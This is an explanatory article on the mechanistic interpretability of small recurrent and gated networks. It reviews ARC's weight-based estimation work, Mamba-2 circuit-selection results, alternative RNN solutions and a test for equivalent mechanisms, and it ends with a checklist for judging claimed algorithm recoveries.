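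Readers of the forum LessWrong soon tried to explain the network. One fitted the inputs to four neurons with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variance, but the reader only partly understood how the weights produce it. Keane found that accuracy rises to 100% when all inputs except the two largest are set to zero, so the mistakes come from interference from the other eight numbers. Removing almost any neuron sharply lowered accuracy, and the network seemed to encode its answer differently depending on whether the largest or the second-largest number came first.

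Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step after a large input. With that pattern fixed, the remaining steps are linear, so one matrix can replace them. This is progress towards an account based on weights, but neither reader used it to estimate accuracy. Such an estimate would have to include the interference from the other eight numbers, which the simplified inputs remove.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for feed-forward networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 neurons, estimates deduced from the weights sometimes matched the error of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. The paper behind this result, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), conjectures that a deduced estimate can match any other estimation procedure, provided the analyst also knows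 how training or selection produced the weights.

Trained networks have structure that random ones lack. AIcrowd, a contest platform that runs a competition on random networks with ARC, says the ultimate goal is to develop methods for trained networks, which it calls "remarkably hard". An ARC researcher says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial case of finding learned structure and using it in an estimate.

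ARC also doubts that the final weights are always enough. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. Weights scrambled this way would defeat any analysis of the finished network, so ARC plans to record structure while training creates it.

### What the difficulty means for gated networks

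The *AlgZoo* recurrent networks have no gates and multiply changing signals only by fixed weights, so their output is a linear function of the inputs once the analyst knows which ReLUs are active. An LSTM can't be simplified this way because its sigmoids and tanhs are not piecewise linear and its gates multiply one changing signal by another. An eight-unit LSTM for the same task would have 400 parameters, and there is no reason to expect it to be easier to explain than the 432-parameter ReLU network.

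Gated linear networks are more promising. After the cleanup, the student in the imitation experiment computes a polynomial, as does its teacher. The average squared difference between two polynomials on standard normal inputs follows from their coefficients and the known averages of powers of x (1 for x², 3 for x⁴ and 15 for x⁶). An analyst could therefore calculate the student's loss from its weights and compare it with the measured loss.

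The regression experiment came close to doing this, but its loss calculation used the formula for one step of gradient descent rather than the trained weights. Replacing that formula with the network's own coefficients would give the kind of estimate ARC requires.

### Two sets of important heads in Mamba-2

A complete explanation may not be the only one. Jiang and Zhang (2026) give the clearest warning of this from a gated language model in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, which studies how Mamba models respond to boundary tokens (newlines and the marker that opens a text). A gate called Δ controls how strongly each token overwrites the state, and it opens unusually wide at these tokens. In the original Mamba, each channel has its own Δ. Mamba-2 groups channels into heads, and all the channels in a head share one Δ.

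Researchers often identify the circuit that handles something as the units that respond to it most strongly. Jiang and Zhang selected a set A of heads whose gate responds to the opening marker but to no other class of token they tested, and a set B of the heads with the highest activations. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, only 13 of the 254 heads in B are also in A.

They then switched off each set and measured, in nats, how much worse the model predicted the next token than with equally many random heads switched off. An increase of one nat divides the probability of the right token by about 2.7 on average. A negative number means that switching off the set did less damage than switching off random heads.

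| Model and tokens | A | B | A without the shared heads | B without the shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3 billion, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7 billion, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7 billion, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Set B does at least as much damage as A in every row, so A can't be the only important set. But the last two columns weaken the case for two separate circuits. Without the shared heads, both sets still do more damage than random heads only for newlines in the larger model. In the other rows, one set's effect comes from the 11 or 13 heads it shares with the other. The results better support the conclusion that either way of selecting heads can miss important ones.

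Jiang and Zhang also found that the signal used to select the heads is a poor guide to what the heads do. Changing the input to Δ in the heads of set A altered the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while switching off the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. However, the change to Δ left a learned constant in place, so the gates still worked at a fixed setting. These heads therefore matter for more than how Δ varies with the input, but the experiment does not show which part of them is responsible.

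The problem did not appear in the original Mamba or in the Pythia Transformers. Jiang and Zhang suspect it arises when many channels share one gate, because a head then has to handle several kinds of token. When they grouped the original Mamba's channels at random, the groups did not behave like Mamba-2's heads, which is consistent with this idea. The models also differ in head size, state size and training data, so the cause is still uncertain.

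They recommend a check that takes two extra runs. After locating a circuit with one method, the analyst selects units with a different method and switches off the units that appear in only one of the two sets.

### When one task has several solutions

The Mamba-2 result concerns one trained network, so it does not show whether separate networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm. Even if they always do, a different algorithm might also work.

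Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that this conclusion can be wrong. They trained 40 tanh networks without gates to add up one of two noisy signals, with ten random seeds at each of four initial weight scales. All 40 found the familiar solution, with a line of resting states for each signal. They then trained a new network with an added penalty when a linear formula could predict an earlier network's activity from the new network's activity. The new network also learned the task, but it oscillated and did not use resting states to hold the total.

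The same method produced networks that remember three bits without stable resting states, the standard solution to that task. These networks sometimes outperformed the standard ones under difficult conditions outside the training range. The match among forty networks therefore showed which solution ordinary training tends to produce, but other solutions existed that it never reached.

*Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) explains this preference in a simple task where the network repeats a number after a delay. The analysis covers linear networks in continuous time, but a discrete-time version shows the idea. Suppose the network receives the number 1 and has to output it two steps later.

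| | One neuron that holds the number | A chain of three neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Input weight | 1 | 0.01 |
| Recurrent weights | 1 | 10 and 10 |
| Values held | 1, 1, 1 | 0.01, 0.1, 1 |
| Sum of squared weights | 2 | about 200 |
| Sum of squared activity | 3 | about 1.01 |
| Final error if noise adds 0.01 at the start | 0.01 | 1 |

Small weights favor the single neuron. Qian and Pehlevan proved that the smallest weights give a recurrent matrix of rank 1, which stores the number along a single direction. Gradient descent from small initial weights leads to a similar solution, even without weight decay. Limiting activity instead leads to high-rank solutions such as the chain, which amplify the number just before the network needs it and are more sensitive to noise.

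This helps explain why analysts so often find minimal algorithms, such as the symmetric version of linear attention in the imitation experiment. The network in that experiment did learn the minimal algorithm, but one trained with a penalty on activity might solve the same task differently. In the low-activity networks, the most active directions were not the ones that most affected the output, so an analyst who kept only the most active directions would miss important parts of the mechanism.

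Ordinary training does not always produce the same solution. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 neurons to switch between four rhythms on command. Each neuron had a learned leak rate, which works like a fixed retention factor, but no input-dependent gates. The networks changed rhythm by activating different neurons, shifting the average activity of all neurons, or changing the timing between neurons so that some rhythms canceled out in the output.

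The mechanism a network used for a given pair of rhythms varied from run to run, but in all 20 runs the neurons behind the slowest rhythm formed a separate group. The loss depended only on the frequencies in the average of all neurons, so it constrained individual neurons unusually little. A claim that training always finds a certain algorithm therefore needs evidence from several runs on the task in question.

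### Comparing two networks without naming their algorithm

If several algorithms are possible, an analyst may want to know whether two networks use the same one before working out what it is. Sun and Toneva propose a way to do this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, published in March 2026. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

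The test of two networks, F and G, works as follows:

1. Make variants of F by changing parts that don't affect its behavior on the task. The variants should still run F's algorithm. Do the same for G.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn the internal activity of one network into that of another.
3. Check whether F is closer to one of its own variants than to G, and whether G is closer to one of its own variants than to F.
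4. Repeat this many times. If F and G share an algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time.

The score is 1 − |s − 1|, where s is how many of the two checks favor a network's own variant, on average. The score is 0 if both checks always do (s = 2) and 1 if each does half the time (s = 1). But it is also 1 if F is always closer to its own variant and G never is, so an analyst should look at the two checks separately.

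Sun and Toneva tried the test on Transformers whose algorithms they knew. They hand-wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 variants of each. Four sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Variants of the same algorithm scored high when compared with each other. Scores averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

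They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on completing sentences with the right person's name, a task that earlier research suggests the two families solve differently. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Two small Pythia models scored higher than expected against GPT-2 models, and the reason is unclear.

No one has yet applied the test to recurrent networks, and two earlier findings suggest where it could go wrong. To make variants, the analyst has to know which parts don't matter, but in Mamba-2 a single method of selecting heads misses some that matter. The test also relies on linear similarity of activity. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues found that this similarity grouped networks by architecture even when their resting states had the same arrangement. An LSTM and a GRU could therefore get a low score even if they keep the same running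 total.

### When a match is forced

Most recoveries start with a candidate algorithm, and an analyst may find a match even in a network that works differently. Sun and Toneva point out that aligning a network with a proposed algorithm is necessary for a correct interpretation but doesn't guarantee it.

The more freedom an analyst has in choosing how to read a network, the greater the risk that the reading does the computation credited to the network. Suppose a network stores a string of 0s and 1s as a binary number, so that 1101 becomes 13. An analyst who claims that it counts 1s could write a table that reads 7, 11, 13 and 14 as "three" and 8 as "one". The counts would always be right, but they would come from the table rather than the network. Limiting the analyst to linear formulas exposes the mistake, because no linear formula could turn the stored numbers into counts.

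Even a linear formula can be too flexible. The one in the imitation experiment would have recovered the key-values of any teacher of the same size. Surprise accounting penalizes this flexibility because every free choice in an explanation adds bits.

Predictions made in advance leave less room for adjustment afterward. The neuron counts from the reference construction, for instance, could have been wrong. Jiang and Zhang recorded their predictions before running their experiments, and some failed. They expected at least three of four other measures of boundary-token behavior to select largely the same units as theirs, with an overlap (units in both sets divided by units in either) above 0.4. The overlap was 0.07 to 0.15, not far above the 0.05 expected by chance.

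Handmade networks can test the method of analysis because their builder already knows the algorithm. If a method recovers a sorting algorithm from a network built to count, the method is unreliable. Handmade networks are usually tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may still fail on trained networks.

Interventions, such as changing the wall signal in the Sokoban network, test whether the network uses the quantities the analyst found. More than one algorithm can be consistent with the results, so an analyst with two candidates should look for an intervention for which they predict different outcomes.

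Training from several seeds shows whether a match is an accident of one run, but it can't rule out other algorithms, as the 40 identical solutions demonstrate. For recurrent networks without gates, Albertini and Sontag's theorem gives a stronger guarantee under its conditions, but no such theorem is known for LSTMs and GRUs.

### A checklist for judging a claimed recovery

1. **Claim:** Do the researchers claim the same outputs on test data, the same function on every input, or the same internal steps?
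2. **Advance predictions:** Did they write down what a match would look like before examining the trained weights, and could the result have contradicted it?
3. **Controls:** Does the same procedure reject random weights and networks that run a different known algorithm?
4. **Coverage:** How many of the neurons that affect the output does the explanation include, and does it account for the network's mistakes?
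5. **Accuracy:** Can they deduce the network's accuracy or loss from its weights, at least as precisely as sampling would at the same cost?
6. **New inputs:** Does the algorithm predict how the network behaves on longer, larger or otherwise unfamiliar inputs, including where it fails?
7. **Interventions:** Do changes to internal quantities have the predicted effects, and does a second way of selecting the important parts lead to the same ones?
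8. **Alternatives:** Do other training runs give the same algorithm, and has anyone deliberately searched for a different one?
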